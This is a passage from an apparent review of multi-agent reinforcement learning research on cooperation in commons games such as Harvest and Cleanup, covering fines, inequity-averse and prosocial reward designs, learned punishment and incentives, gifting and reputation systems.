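Perolat and colleagues designed their game to resemble one that economists and ecologists had already tested on people. In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (2010), Janssen, Holahan, Ostrom and colleagues put 165 people into 33 groups of five. Each person steered a figure around a 29-by-29 grid and collected tokens worth 2 cents each, which grew back faster near other tokens. A round lasted four minutes and started with 210 tokens. A group that collected everything at once would get only a few more than 210. The best strategy is to keep about half the squares full until near the end and then clear them, which yields an average of 665 tokens.

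Groups that could neither talk nor punish emptied the grid within about 90 seconds, and they did so faster in the second and third rounds than in the first. The agents in the second phase also got worse with practice.

When group members could exchange text messages before a round, their harvest rose by about 92 tokens, from a base of about 298. A common plan was for everyone to wait a set time before harvesting. Groups that had talked in the first three rounds continued to do well after they lost access to the chat.

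In some rounds, people could pay one of their own tokens to remove two from someone else. They used this option in only half of the rounds that allowed it, and without conversation it did not raise the harvest. In the public goods experiments described earlier, by contrast, punishment pushed contributions close to 100 percent. People there decided only how much to give, so anyone who was punished could guess why. In the token game, Janssen and colleagues point out, a fine might be for how much a person took, where they took it or how fast they were moving. People who had been fined slowed down if their group could talk, but behaved like everyone else if it could not.

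People in these experiments also established territories. In Janssen and Ostrom's *TURFS in the lab* (2008), groups that met face to face informally agreed to divide the space and slow the harvest, while groups that could not communicate exhausted the resource quickly. In *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons*, by Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues (2008), half of the people paid to switch from open access to private property when given the option. Perolat and colleagues cite the human territories as a parallel to their own result. The outcomes are similar, but the people in *TURFS in the lab* agreed on their boundaries, whereas the lone armed agent imposed its own.

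### Fines in place of time-outs

The time-out beam protects apples even if the agent it hits learns nothing, because that agent cannot pick apples while it is removed from the game. A fined agent stays in the game, so a fine protects apples only if it changes what that agent does. A fine is therefore a cleaner test of whether agents learn from punishment.

In 2018, Hughes and colleagues added a fining beam to both Harvest and Cleanup. A hit takes 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the target's, and a miss takes nothing. The fine is far harsher than anything in the human experiments, where each token spent on punishment removed two from the target. It also gives a learning agent a much clearer signal than a time-out does, because the loss of 50 arrives at once, while an agent in time-out only misses the chance to collect some apples, and loses nothing if the orchard is bare.

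Punishing is less profitable for a selfish agent with the fining beam than with the time-out beam. A time-out hit can benefit the shooter as soon as apples run short, because it removes a competitor. A shooter using the fining beam loses 1 unit of reward and leaves the competitor in place, so it gains only if the target later picks less or keeps away. The rest of the group shares that benefit without giving up any reward, which introduces the problem of second-order free-riding. Every fining hit also destroys 51 units of reward in total, so Hughes and colleagues report the number of apples eaten in Harvest separately from the total return.

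Perolat and colleagues argued that time-outs are more realistic than fines because they affect play as well as scores. A reviewer of their paper saw the two as simply different incentives and asked for a direct comparison. The 2018 games do not provide one because they use five agents instead of twelve, different growth rates and a different learning algorithm, any of which could explain a difference in results.

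### Why selfish learners failed in both games

In the 2018 study by Hughes and colleagues, the selfish agents learned with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a method that adjusts the policy directly, making an action more likely if it turned out better than the agent had predicted. They failed to reach a good outcome for the group in either game. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the collective action problem and to the difficulty of credit assignment, or working out which earlier action caused a later reward or loss.

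In Harvest, an agent that picks the last apple in a patch immediately receives a reward of 1, but the patch stops growing fruit. That loss is spread over hundreds of steps and over every agent that would have picked there. The agent receives no negative reward for the pick and only finds fewer apples later, which could have many causes besides its own pick, including the actions of the other four agents.

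Cleanup has the same delay, but here the agent has to connect a present loss with a later benefit. An agent that leaves the field to clean gives up apples it might have found, and the apples its cleaning makes possible appear later and elsewhere. If it returns in time to eat some, it will still earn less than the agents that never left. So even an agent that correctly learned what cleaning does would have reason to leave it to the others. The fining beam did not solve the problem in either game, since a selfish agent loses reward for each hit it makes and gains nothing immediately. To address this, Hughes and colleagues made agents dislike unequal rewards, partly because that dislike takes effect as soon as an offence occurs.

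### What recent baselines achieve

Newer algorithms have not removed the problem. Guo, Shi and colleagues tested selfish agents in *SocialJax* with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that limits how far the policy can change in one update. They compared these with agents that counted another agent's apple as worth half of one of their own, and with agents that all received the same shared reward. The average scores were:

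| Game | Own reward only | Others' apples count half | Fully shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, open map | 67 | 283 | 420 |
| Harvest, closed rooms | 71 | 311 | 338 |
| Cleanup | 0 | 1,780 | 970 |

The gap between the first column and the others shows how much the selfish agents left uncollected. The zero in Cleanup occurs because, in this version, at least three agents must clean before any apples grow, so an agent that tries cleaning on its own sees no result and has nothing to learn from.

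With fewer agents, the failure can be milder. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) describes a two-player Cleanup in which the baseline learners settled into one cleaner and one free-rider. They earned some reward, but less than two agents could earn by sharing the work. One plausible reason the failure was milder is that a cleaner with only one companion eats a larger share of the apples that grow because of its cleaning.

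In October 2026, Mohamed and colleagues reported that independent learners still fail to cooperate in both games. The same month, Guo, Fang and colleagues reported that most of the language models they tested in a simulated orchard also did little better than a simple greedy strategy.

In *SocialJax*, selfish PPO agents scored only slightly higher in closed rooms (71) than in the open orchard (67). Each room has one entrance, which an agent can defend by zapping intruders with a beam, much as on the walled maps of 2017. The small difference is some evidence against the idea that selfish agents will solve the commons problem by fencing off the resource.

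## Giving agents social preferences: envy, guilt and concern for others

In Harvest and Cleanup, a selfish agent does damage that doesn't immediately reduce its own reward. People in a similar position often immediately resent a neighbour who takes too much, or feel bad about taking too much themselves. Researchers can roughly imitate these reactions in an agent by adding a term to its reward that depends on how the other agents are doing. This term is called an intrinsic reward, and the points from the game are called the extrinsic reward.

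### From a formula about fairness to a running score

Hughes and colleagues started from a model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999 to explain why people will give up money to make an outcome more equal. If N players earn r₁, r₂ and so on, player i values the outcome at

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Both sums run over all the other players j. The α term, which Hughes and colleagues loosely call envy, penalizes a player for earning less than others. The β term, which they call guilt, penalizes a player for earning more.

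In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, a player who defects on a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Guilt lowers the value of that outcome to 4 − 4β, so a player whose guilt weight β is above 1/4 would rather cooperate and get 3. Envy only makes exploitation more painful for the cooperator, but it can help the group if players are able to punish, because it gives them a motive to do so.

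The formula compares final payoffs, but agents in Harvest eat their apples at different moments. If two agents took turns eating, each would be guilty on one step and envious on the next, although they were doing equally well. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running scores, called traces:

eⱼ(t) = γλ × eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

Here γ is the discount factor and λ sets how fast old rewards fade. At every step the trace shrinks a little and then grows by agent j's latest reward. Each agent can see all the traces, which replace the payoffs inside the two sums.

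Suppose an agent in a group of five has a trace of 2, the others have 6, 2, 2 and 2, and α is 5. The agent is 4 behind one player and level with the rest, so its shortfalls sum to 4. Dividing by N − 1 gives 1, and multiplying by α gives a penalty of 5 on that step, as much as the agent would gain from five apples. It keeps losing nearly that much on each step until the gap closes.

Hughes and colleagues tried many weights and got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. The guilt weight is small, but the penalty adds up because it recurs on every step until the trace has faded. If a trace keeps 97.5 percent of its value from one step to the next, an agent that eats an apple while nobody else has any loses 0.05 at once, slightly less on the next step, and so on. Before discounting, these losses total 2, twice the reward for the apple.

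### What guilt and envy did in the two games

Guilt worked well in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two learned to clean large amounts of waste consistently, and the group earned a high total reward without needing punishment. An agent that is ahead can shrink the gap by cleaning, because that makes more apples grow for the others.

But most of the group had to be guilty for this to work, and Hughes and colleagues concede that their guilty agents are quite exploitable. A simple model in their supplement helps explain why. Over a short period, a defector earns d and a cooperator earns a smaller amount c. If x of the N players cooperate, the group average is (d − c)x/N below d. A guilty defector loses b times that gap, so it feels no guilt when everyone else defects too. Cooperating is better only if b × x/N is greater than 1. With b at 2, more than half the group must already be cooperating.

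In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, even when all five agents had it. Hughes and colleagues suggest that agents there learn to overharvest first, so there are too few cooperators for guilt to have much effect. The guilt signal is also noisy, because an agent's lead over the others changes with the arrangement of the apples.

Envy had the opposite pattern. It did not help in Cleanup, where a fine lowers the reward for staying in the field but does not raise the reward for cleaning. In Harvest, a single envious agent among five could sustain the orchard by fining the agents that took too much. In the worked example, a fine takes 50 from the leader's trace and 1 from the punisher's. The punisher's penalty falls from 5 to 3.75, and the remaining penalty comes from now being 1 behind each of the other three agents. Because the punisher gains from imposing the fine, this avoids second-order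 free-riding.

With this solution, the agents ate many more apples, but fines destroyed much of what the group gained. The solution may also depend on how many agents are envious. Mohamed and colleagues trained seven inequity-averse agents in their version of Harvest, and the group ended with an average total of −1,935. These agents almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. The two experiments also differ in learning algorithm and map, so the number of envious agents is only one possible cause of the difference in results.

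To test why the preferences worked, Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt signal in Cleanup and the envy signal in Harvest. The benefit disappeared in both games. Delaying a penalty doesn't change its total before discounting, so a change in overall incentives can't fully explain the original success. The better explanation is that immediate penalties make credit assignment easier. They arrive while an agent is overharvesting or neglecting the river, so the agent can connect them with that behavior. Hughes and colleagues call this an "early warning system".

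### Aiming for a share of the reward

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) lists several types besides the purely selfish one. A competitive person wants the largest possible lead over others, a prosocial person wants the highest combined total, and an altruist wants the most for others.

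McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into an angle. If an agent earns rᵢ and the others earn r̄ on average, the reward angle is

θ = arctan(r̄ / rᵢ)

An agent that earns everything is at 0°, equal earnings give 45°, and an agent that earns nothing while others earn something is at 90°. Each agent has a target angle and receives

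Uᵢ = rᵢ − w × |target − θ|

where w sets how much the target matters. The angle depends only on how the reward is divided, so an agent with a target of 45° pays no penalty in either equal poverty or equal wealth. It prefers the wealth only because its own reward, rᵢ, is larger.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or a version of Harvest. In some populations all agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average.

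| Targets in the population | Harvest: total reward | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| all 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| all 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform altruists earned a lot in total but shared it very unevenly. Every agent wanted the others to have the apples, but some agents still had to eat them for the group to earn any reward. Most agents settled into serving the group, while a few specialised in collecting the reward, against their own preference.

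McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps, but their comparison doesn't separate the effect of diversity from that of the average target. They trained uniform populations only at 0°, 45° and 90°, so the best mixed population, which averaged 75°, has no uniform counterpart. At 45°, where both kinds exist, mixing made little difference. In Harvest, they found that a wider spread of targets was associated with a slightly higher median reward when the average target was high. They found no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup.

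The evidence that the targets changed behaviour is stronger. Within a mixed population, agents with higher targets more often spared the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents. In Cleanup, they cleaned more and left for the river while apples were still in view.

### Rewarding influence

An agent can also have a social motive that makes no reference to anyone's earnings. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, rewards an agent for actions that change what other agents do. The influence of agent i's action aᵢ in state s is

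Σ D( p(aⱼ | aᵢ, s) ‖ p(aⱼ | s) )

The sum runs over the other agents j. The term p(aⱼ | aᵢ, s) gives the probabilities of j's next action given what i did, and p(aⱼ | s) averages those probabilities over everything i could have done. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose i is equally likely to go left or right, and j follows i's direction 90 percent of the time. Averaged over i's options, j goes each way half the time, so the influence of either move is about 0.37, compared with 0 if j ignored i.

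To calculate this influence, an agent can learn a model of the others and use it to predict how they would have responded to a different action. Agents with the influence reward earned more as a group than strong baseline learners, which often failed to learn at all. The link to cooperation is less obvious for influence than for guilt, because an agent can also influence another by threatening it, and the formula measures only how much behaviour changes, not whether anyone benefits.

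### Letting the motive evolve

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, objected to "hand-crafted" motives and let a process like natural selection find one. Each agent adds to its extrinsic reward the output of a tiny neural network:

u = vᵀ max(Wᵀf + b, 0)

The list f contains one number for each player, with the agent's own first. Each number is either a trace of recent rewards or an estimate of future rewards. The values in v, W and b determine what the agent cares about, and they start out arbitrary. Because the network uses the same "max" operation as Fehr and Schmidt's formula, suitable values make it roughly reproduce envy or guilt.

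Agents learn their policies by reinforcement learning while their motives stay fixed. On a slower timescale, the program copies successful networks with small random changes. Evolutionary theory predicts that this will fail to produce altruism if each agent carries its own motive and meets partners at random, because helping lowers an altruist's own reward while its selfish partners benefit. In one approach to this problem, Wang and colleagues matched cooperative agents with each other. In another, they gave all five players in a game the same reward network and copied that network according to the group's total reward, while policies still spread according to individual reward. Agents with the shared reward network evolved motives that resolved both Harvest and Cleanup.

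### Adding fairness to concern for others

Recent methods try to combine concern for others with concern for equality. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, which appeared in 2026 but carries the header of a 2022 conference, uses the formula

u = (a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where a is the weight on the agent's own reward, and a lower ρ makes inequality more costly. With a at 0.5 and ρ at 1, a split of 4 and 0 is worth 2, the same as a split of 2 and 2. With ρ at 0.5, the unequal split is worth only 1. The agents apply this formula to expected future rewards, so an agent that has just cleaned the river gets credit for the apples about to grow.

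With this method, both agents became cleaners in nine of ten runs of a two-player Cleanup where the cleaning beam failed half the time, compared with two of ten for inequity-averse agents. However, most of the tests used groups of two, and the method's agents tended not to punish free-riders.

Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, replaced rewards with their logarithms. Each agent maximises

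log(own return) + a × Σ log(return of each other agent)

On this scale, raising someone from 1 apple to 2 counts as much as raising someone else from 10 to 20, so agents gain most by helping the poorest. In a seven-player Cleanup game with the parameter *a* set to 1, the group ate about 120 apples per game. Agents that maximised the total ate about 40, because only two of them learned to harvest while the rest cleaned or did nothing. The games lasted only 100 steps, and Xu and colleagues have no proof that the learning converges.

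Agents did better with partial concern for others than with complete concern. Among the values Xu and colleagues compared, a = 0.7 gave the largest harvest and a = 1 the smallest. In the *SocialJax* version of Cleanup, agents also did better when others' apples counted half than when they shared everything. An agent that shares everything receives reward whenever anyone eats, whatever it has just done, so it struggles to learn which of its actions help.

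### Unequal agents and hidden rewards

A preference for equal rewards can work badly when agents have unequal opportunities. *Fairness over Equality* describes a version of Harvest in which five agents earn 1.5 per apple and five earn 0.5. With ordinary inequity aversion, the low earners fell behind, received large envy penalties and stopped moving. With social value orientation, the low earners aimed their time-out beams at the high earners, whether or not those agents had overharvested, because this narrowed the reward gap.

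The proposed correction rescales each agent's trace before any comparison:

(trace − lowest so far) / (highest so far − lowest so far)

Each agent then compares how well the others are doing by their own standards. Designers can also give stronger social motives to agents whose actions have larger effects. Agents get their information only from those they can see. In the unequal Harvest, the corrected agents fired less at the high earners and made the orchard last longer. One drawback of rescaling is that an agent that has never had much will look well off on very little. Whether that is fair depends on why it has so little, which the formula doesn't account for.

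Most of these methods also let every agent see the others' rewards, which people can't do. In the method of Mohamed and colleagues, agents don't have this access. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does. It then applies the same model to what another agent saw and did, to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place.

In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents did better with these estimates than with the true rewards, provided they also estimated what each agent was about to earn. Each of the five agents took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. Together they collected about 12 percent fewer apples than the study's most productive group, benevolent agents with access to true rewards, which collected 1,530. In that group, the two poorest members did 96 percent of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing.

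That result came from agents that could see the whole map. When they could see only their surroundings, the inequity-averse version failed because the estimates of future earnings became misleading. Another version, which used the estimates to adjust how strongly agents learned from each action, kept working. Both versions still require agents to receive one another's observations and actions during training, so they only partly remove the unrealistic access to other agents' information.

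### Did the designers put the cooperation in by hand?

An obvious objection is that these experiments only recover what the designers put in, since an agent built to dislike being ahead will share and one built to value others' rewards will help. Dong, Li and colleagues, in *Beyond Mandatory Federations* (2025), criticise earlier methods for relying on manually designed rewards and private information. Their method instead lets agents join groups voluntarily and exchange policy parameters. These agents earned more in Cleanup and Harvest than inequity-averse or influence-seeking ones, although sharing policy parameters is hardly less intrusive than sharing rewards.

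Hughes and colleagues reply that they built in a preference that real people have, to study how it affects a group. In dictator games, where one person decides how much of a sum to give a stranger, most people give between 10 and 50 percent. The agents behaved similarly in small tests modelled on these games. Guilty agents pressed a button that sent their own apples to another player, and envious agents pressed one that destroyed a richer player's apples. Pressing either button earned no extrinsic reward, and selfish agents did not press them.

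The reply is valid but limited. The designers specified a dislike of inequality, but no rule required any agent to clean a river or fine an overharvester. Nor did the preference guarantee cooperation, since envy failed to produce it in Cleanup and guilt barely helped in Harvest. Those failures are informative because nobody could have predicted them from the formula alone.

Human behaviour gives much less support for the strengths of these preferences than for the preferences themselves. Hughes and colleagues chose the weights that gave the strongest results in the games, and McKee and colleagues chose those that gave the highest total reward. Fehr and Schmidt expected people to mind being behind more than being ahead, but the evidence on this is mixed and falls far short of supporting a ratio of 100 to 1. The experiments therefore show that human kinds of preference can produce cooperation,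 but they don't show that these preferences would do so at the strengths found in people.

They also leave open where such preferences come from. Wang and colleagues come closest to an answer, but they selected the shared reward network for the group's total reward, so the designers chose how motives were selected instead of choosing the motives directly. Without some such rule, exploitation of guilty agents becomes a serious problem, because a selfish agent that joined them would earn more and selection would favour it.

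## Learning to punish and reward other learners

An envious agent in Harvest fines overharvesters because each fine shrinks its own envy penalty, a motive that a selfish agent lacks. Suppose one agent in a group of five is about to strip a patch, and a hit from the fining beam, which takes 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the target's, would make it hold back. The patch then produces ten extra apples, two for each agent. The punisher ends up 1 ahead, but each of the three bystanders ends up 2 ahead, so agents are tempted to leave the punishing to others, which is called second-order free-riding. If the patch produced only four extra apples, the punisher's share would be 0.8, and it would lose 0.2 by punishing.

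Delay makes the problem worse. If the ten apples arrive 100 steps later, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 values its two apples at about 0.73, less than the 1 it loses by firing. This calculation also assumes that the target already responds to fines. A target that is still learning changes its policy gradually over many games, but the punisher's algorithm credits a shot only with rewards that follow in the same game. The punisher may therefore learn only that firing reduces its reward by 1.

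### When punishing pays the punisher

Punishing can still be worthwhile if it brings the punisher a private benefit, as the time-out beam does. A hit removes the rival for 25 steps. If the rival would have eaten an apple every five steps and the shooter can reach those apples, the shooter gains up to five apples, whether or not the rival learns from the hit. But the best target is then whoever is competing for the same apples, and that agent may not have overharvested.

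Designers can also give the penalty to the agent that imposes it, as Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien did in *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (2021). Their program pairs agents at random at every step. Each agent chooses whether to cooperate and picks an action to punish. If its partner took that action, the partner loses the penalty from its reward and the agent gains it. In a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma with a penalty of 2, independent learners reached full cooperation after about 500 steps. In public goods games with 32, 64 and 128 agents, more than 90 percent of the agents came to cooperate.

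In the large games, the penalties were far larger than the gain from free-riding. With 64 agents, a free-rider saved about 0.97 per step, and the penalty in the run that Schmid and colleagues describe in detail was 160. The rule also rewards agents for punishing any action, whether cooperation or defection. Late in training, about 50 of the 64 agents cooperated and punished defection, ten cooperated and punished cooperation, and four defected and punished cooperation. Since about 60 agents were cooperating, the 14 that punished cooperation were rewarded far more often than the 50 that punished defection. A selfish agent among the 50 would have gained by switching to punishing cooperation.

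Schmid and colleagues found no stable equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma with penalties, and suggest that cooperation lasted because the agents explored less as training went on. Cooperation might not survive among agents that keep exploring.

This method needs little information. An agent in the large games sees what fraction of the group cooperated in the last step, and the program checks the partner's action. Separately owned agents could have this information, but their owners would also have to accept a system that transfers reward from one agent to another.

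### Can a good reputation repay the punisher?

People who punish wrongdoers may gain standing, and others may prefer them as partners. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, tested whether this is enough to motivate learning agents. (The AAAI conference reprinted the study's abstract in March 2026, but the experiments are older.)

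Five agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each. In some versions, agents chose their partners at the start of an episode based on everyone's reputation. After each round they could punish their own partner (direct punishment), a player in another pair (third-party punishment), or both. Cooperating raised an agent's reputation by 1 and defecting lowered it by 1. Punishing a defector raised it by 2, while punishing a cooperator lowered it by 3.

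Each punishment reduced the punisher's reward by 10 and the target's by 3. Under one scheme, an agent that punished a defector got 7 back, for a net loss of 3. No population learned to punish, and all of them ended in defection, even with reputation and partner choice. Under the other scheme, the agent got 12 back, for a net gain of 2, and every combination of mechanisms led to cooperation.

This is strong evidence that reputation does not solve second-order free-riding, at least for these learners. One likely reason is that punishing reduces an agent's reward immediately, while a better reputation helps only when others choose partners for a later episode.

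The remaining results all depend on the net gain of 2, which comes from the environment and not from the offender. Third-party punishment produced more cooperation than direct punishment, and combining the two produced the most. Yet direct punishment gave the highest total reward and the combination gave the lowest. With direct punishment, defection stayed common for several hundred episodes, so agents had many chances to practise punishing defectors and eventually stopped punishing cooperators. With third-party punishment, cooperation spread so early that agents saw few defectors, and some kept punishing cooperators, which lowered the rewards of both the punisher and the punished. With both kinds of punishment, agents had twice as many opportunities to make this mistake.

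Every agent in the study saw complete and accurate reputations, and the simulation's rules determined which punishments were just. Agents with different owners would need a record-keeper they all trusted to track reputations and judge punishments.

### Punishment as a built-in rule

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a formula for punishing. The agent trains a network to identify which actions by another agent would most reduce its own reward. The network assigns each action a probability, and an action counts as a defection if its probability is above the average across all actions. The most harmful action draws the full fine, and milder defections draw a fraction of it. In a public goods game that allowed partial contributions, the fraction was 1 for giving nothing, 0.79 and 0.70 for two levels of partial contribution,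 and 0 for contributing fully.

The agent also punishes only some of the time. Its probability of punishing a defection is 1 minus the share of past periods in which punishment failed to reduce the target's defections. If punishment failed in three periods out of ten, the agent punishes the next defection with probability 0.7.

The fines range from 0.4 to 2.1 depending on the game, compared with 50 for the fining beam, and the punisher loses as much reward as the target. Tang and colleagues tested the method in the Coin Game, Snowdrift, a Stag Hunt and Foraging. In the Coin Game, an agent that takes a coin of its partner's colour reduces the partner's reward by 2. In Snowdrift, one agent gives up reward to clear snow that blocks everyone. In Foraging, some agents can eat forbidden berries, which makes the ordinary ones less valuable. The table gives the group's total reward from the game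 itself, averaged over five runs.

| Version | Coin Game | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439.3 |
| Punishes every defection | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 438.8 |
| Untrained defection detector | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 |

Knowing what to punish is essential. Punishing only part of the time adds almost nothing when all agents use the method, because they soon learn to avoid fines, but it saves the punisher money against an opponent that always defects.

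The method doesn't solve second-order free-riding, because the agents can't choose to stop punishing. This is visible in Tang and colleagues' own analysis of the public goods game. With n players, an endowment e, a multiplier r and a fine δ from each of the others, contributing changes an agent's reward by

er/n − e + (n − 1)δ

With five players, an endowment of 1 and a multiplier of 3, the net gain from contributing is 0.6 − 1 + 4δ, which is positive once δ exceeds 0.1. The formula omits the agent's loss from punishing others, because that loss is the same whether or not the agent contributes. An agent that could stop fining others would avoid the loss, while the other four would still deter free-riding. In the Coin Game, rival agents that could choose punishment as an ordinary action failed to learn to use it effectively.

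To apply the formula, an agent needs its own reward and the actions of the agents it can see. The published learning rule also uses all the agents' observations to estimate future reward, and separate owners would be less willing to share those. The owners would also have to agree to install the formula, and each would prefer that only the others install it.

### Paying other agents to change

Rewards raise the same timing problem as fines. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a game called Escape Room. Two agents start in the middle of a room. One can lose 1 point to pull a lever that opens the door, and the other then earns 10 points by leaving. An agent also loses 1 point if it goes to the door while nobody pulls the lever. Selfish learners never solve this game. The agent at the door could reward its partner for pulling the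 lever, but the partner's behavior changes only over many games, so ordinary reinforcement learning gives the rewarding agent little evidence that the reward works.

Yang and colleagues' method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), gives each agent a second network besides its policy. This incentive function takes in what the agent sees and what the others just did, and puts out a payment to each of them. Training has three steps. The agents play a game. Each recipient j then updates its policy settings θⱼ in the usual way, with payments counted as part of its reward:

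θ̂ⱼ = θⱼ + β × (policy gradient, including payments)

Finally, the agents play again with their new policies, and each giver i adjusts the settings η of its incentive function to raise its own return J from the game. It finds the direction by following the effect of a payment through the recipient's update:

∂J/∂η = Σⱼ (∂θ̂ⱼ/∂η) × (∂J/∂θ̂ⱼ)

The first factor measures how a change in the payments would change the recipient's new policy, and the second measures how that policy change would affect the giver's return. Suppose an extra unit of payment would make the partner 2 percentage points more likely to pull the lever after its next update. The agent at the door gets 10 if the lever is pulled and −1 if it isn't, a difference of 11, so the extra unit earns it 0.22 on average in the next game.

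The method also subtracts a weighted penalty for the rewards given. If the partner already pulls the lever half the time and the penalty has full weight, the extra unit of reward adds 0.5 to the penalty but gains the giver only 0.22. The giver would then reduce the reward, although a lasting change in the partner's behaviour might have gained it many times what it gave. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and propose looking several updates ahead.

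In Escape Room, groups with LIO still came close to the best possible total, which is 9 with two players and 8 with three, two of whom must pull the lever. Agents that had "give a reward" as an ordinary action sometimes succeeded, but their results varied widely between runs. In a two-player Cleanup, one LIO agent did the cleaning while the other ate almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they collected far more than inequity-averse agents did, and nearly as much as a single program trained to control both players. For much of training, the harvester rewarded shots that removed waste more than shots that missed. Later it rewarded misses too, probably because the cleaner no longer missed and the harvester had stopped learning the difference.

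An agent can also use rewards to exploit other learners. When Yang and colleagues paired an LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the LIO agent rewarded its partner for cooperating and then defected on it. The pair's total reward from the game was about −3, compared with −2 for two cooperators. Recipients cannot refuse these rewards, and an owner who lets outsiders add to an agent's reward lets them retrain it.

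LIO needs more information than the other methods. In its basic form, a giver knows the recipient's policy parameters and exactly how the recipient learns. Yang and colleagues also built a version that estimates the policy from behaviour, and it solved both forms of Escape Room, though more slowly. This version still needs the recipient's observations, actions and rewards, and assumes that the recipient learns by reinforcement. Companies with competing products would have good reason to hide their agents' observations and rewards.

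Later work by Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, trains an agent on sequences of many games during which its partners keep learning. The agent remembers earlier games and gets credit for rewards in later ones, so it can discover how its behaviour changes its partners without access to their policies or learning rules. It influences them through its moves in the game rather than through payments. These agents learned to cooperate in a demanding sequential social dilemma. However, they must first train with learning partners, and a real partner might learn differently from those in training.

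Center on Long-Term Risk's *Towards cooperation in learning games* studies agents deployed by different actors. Its agents follow a learning plan that maximises some measure of total welfare, and they punish a partner that departs from it. Because each agent cannot fully see its partner's policy, it has to infer from behaviour whether the partner is keeping to the plan, and it could mistakenly punish a partner that was only learning slowly.

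### Gifts

Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, took a much simpler approach. They added a gift action to Harvest and let ten ordinary deep Q-network agents learn how to use it. Each gift was a reward of 1, divided among the other agents within range. Under a zero-sum rule, the giver lost 1. Under two other rules, the gift came from an allowance that the giver could not use for itself, either 40 per game or 1 for every two apples collected.

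The orchard collapsed between about games 1,500 and 3,500 for all agents except the zero-sum ones. Generosity explains little of this difference. During training, a gift made at random reduced a zero-sum agent's reward by 1 whenever another agent was in range. Lupu and Precup think that the zero-sum agents therefore learned early to remove neighbours with the time-out beam, and so could already aim it well when apples became scarce.

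Gifts may also have encouraged some restraint. When the researchers switched off both beams, zero-sum agents harvested more sustainably than the others for a while midway through training, though they too became greedy in the end. By then, gifts had almost disappeared under all three rules. An agent does better by keeping its reward while others give, and these agents could not tell one another apart, so they could not favour those that gave.

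*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) proves that zero-sum gifts create no new pure-strategy equilibrium (a pair of fixed choices that neither player would change alone) in a one-shot game, so mutual defection remains the only one in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In coordination games, which already have a good equilibrium, gifts made selfish learners more likely to reach it, because a gift can make trying to cooperate less risky for the partner. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) has each agent pass on a share of its reward according to its inferred relationship with the recipient, so giving no longer depends on an agent discovering that a particular gift benefits the giver.

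### Reputation and gossip

An agent gives up much less reward by refusing to help a known defector than by fining it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, refusing even increases the agent's own payoff in the current round. It may damage the agent's reputation, depending on how the group judges the refusal.

*Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) tested this with 500 learners that met at random for single rounds. Each learner saw only its own reputation and its partner's, either good or bad. After every round, a central judge gave each learner a new reputation according to one of several rules. The table shows the reputation that each act earned.

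| Rule | Refusing a bad partner | Refusing a good partner | Helping a bad partner | Helping a good partner | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | good | bad | bad | good | cooperation |
| Simple Standing | good | bad | good | good | cooperation |
| Image Score | bad | bad | good | good | defection |
| Shunning | bad | bad | bad | good | defection |

Both successful rules let an agent refuse a bad partner and keep its good reputation. Under the other two, refusing damages the refuser's reputation, so sanctioning again harms the agent that does it and the second-order problem returns. This may also explain why Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents all defected in a separate test with reputation but no punishment or partner choice. Their reputations rose whenever they cooperated and fell whenever they defected, regardless of the partner, much as under Image Score.

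A good rule did not always produce cooperation, which spread only after enough agents had learned to treat good and bad partners differently. Some learning algorithms reached that threshold more reliably than others.

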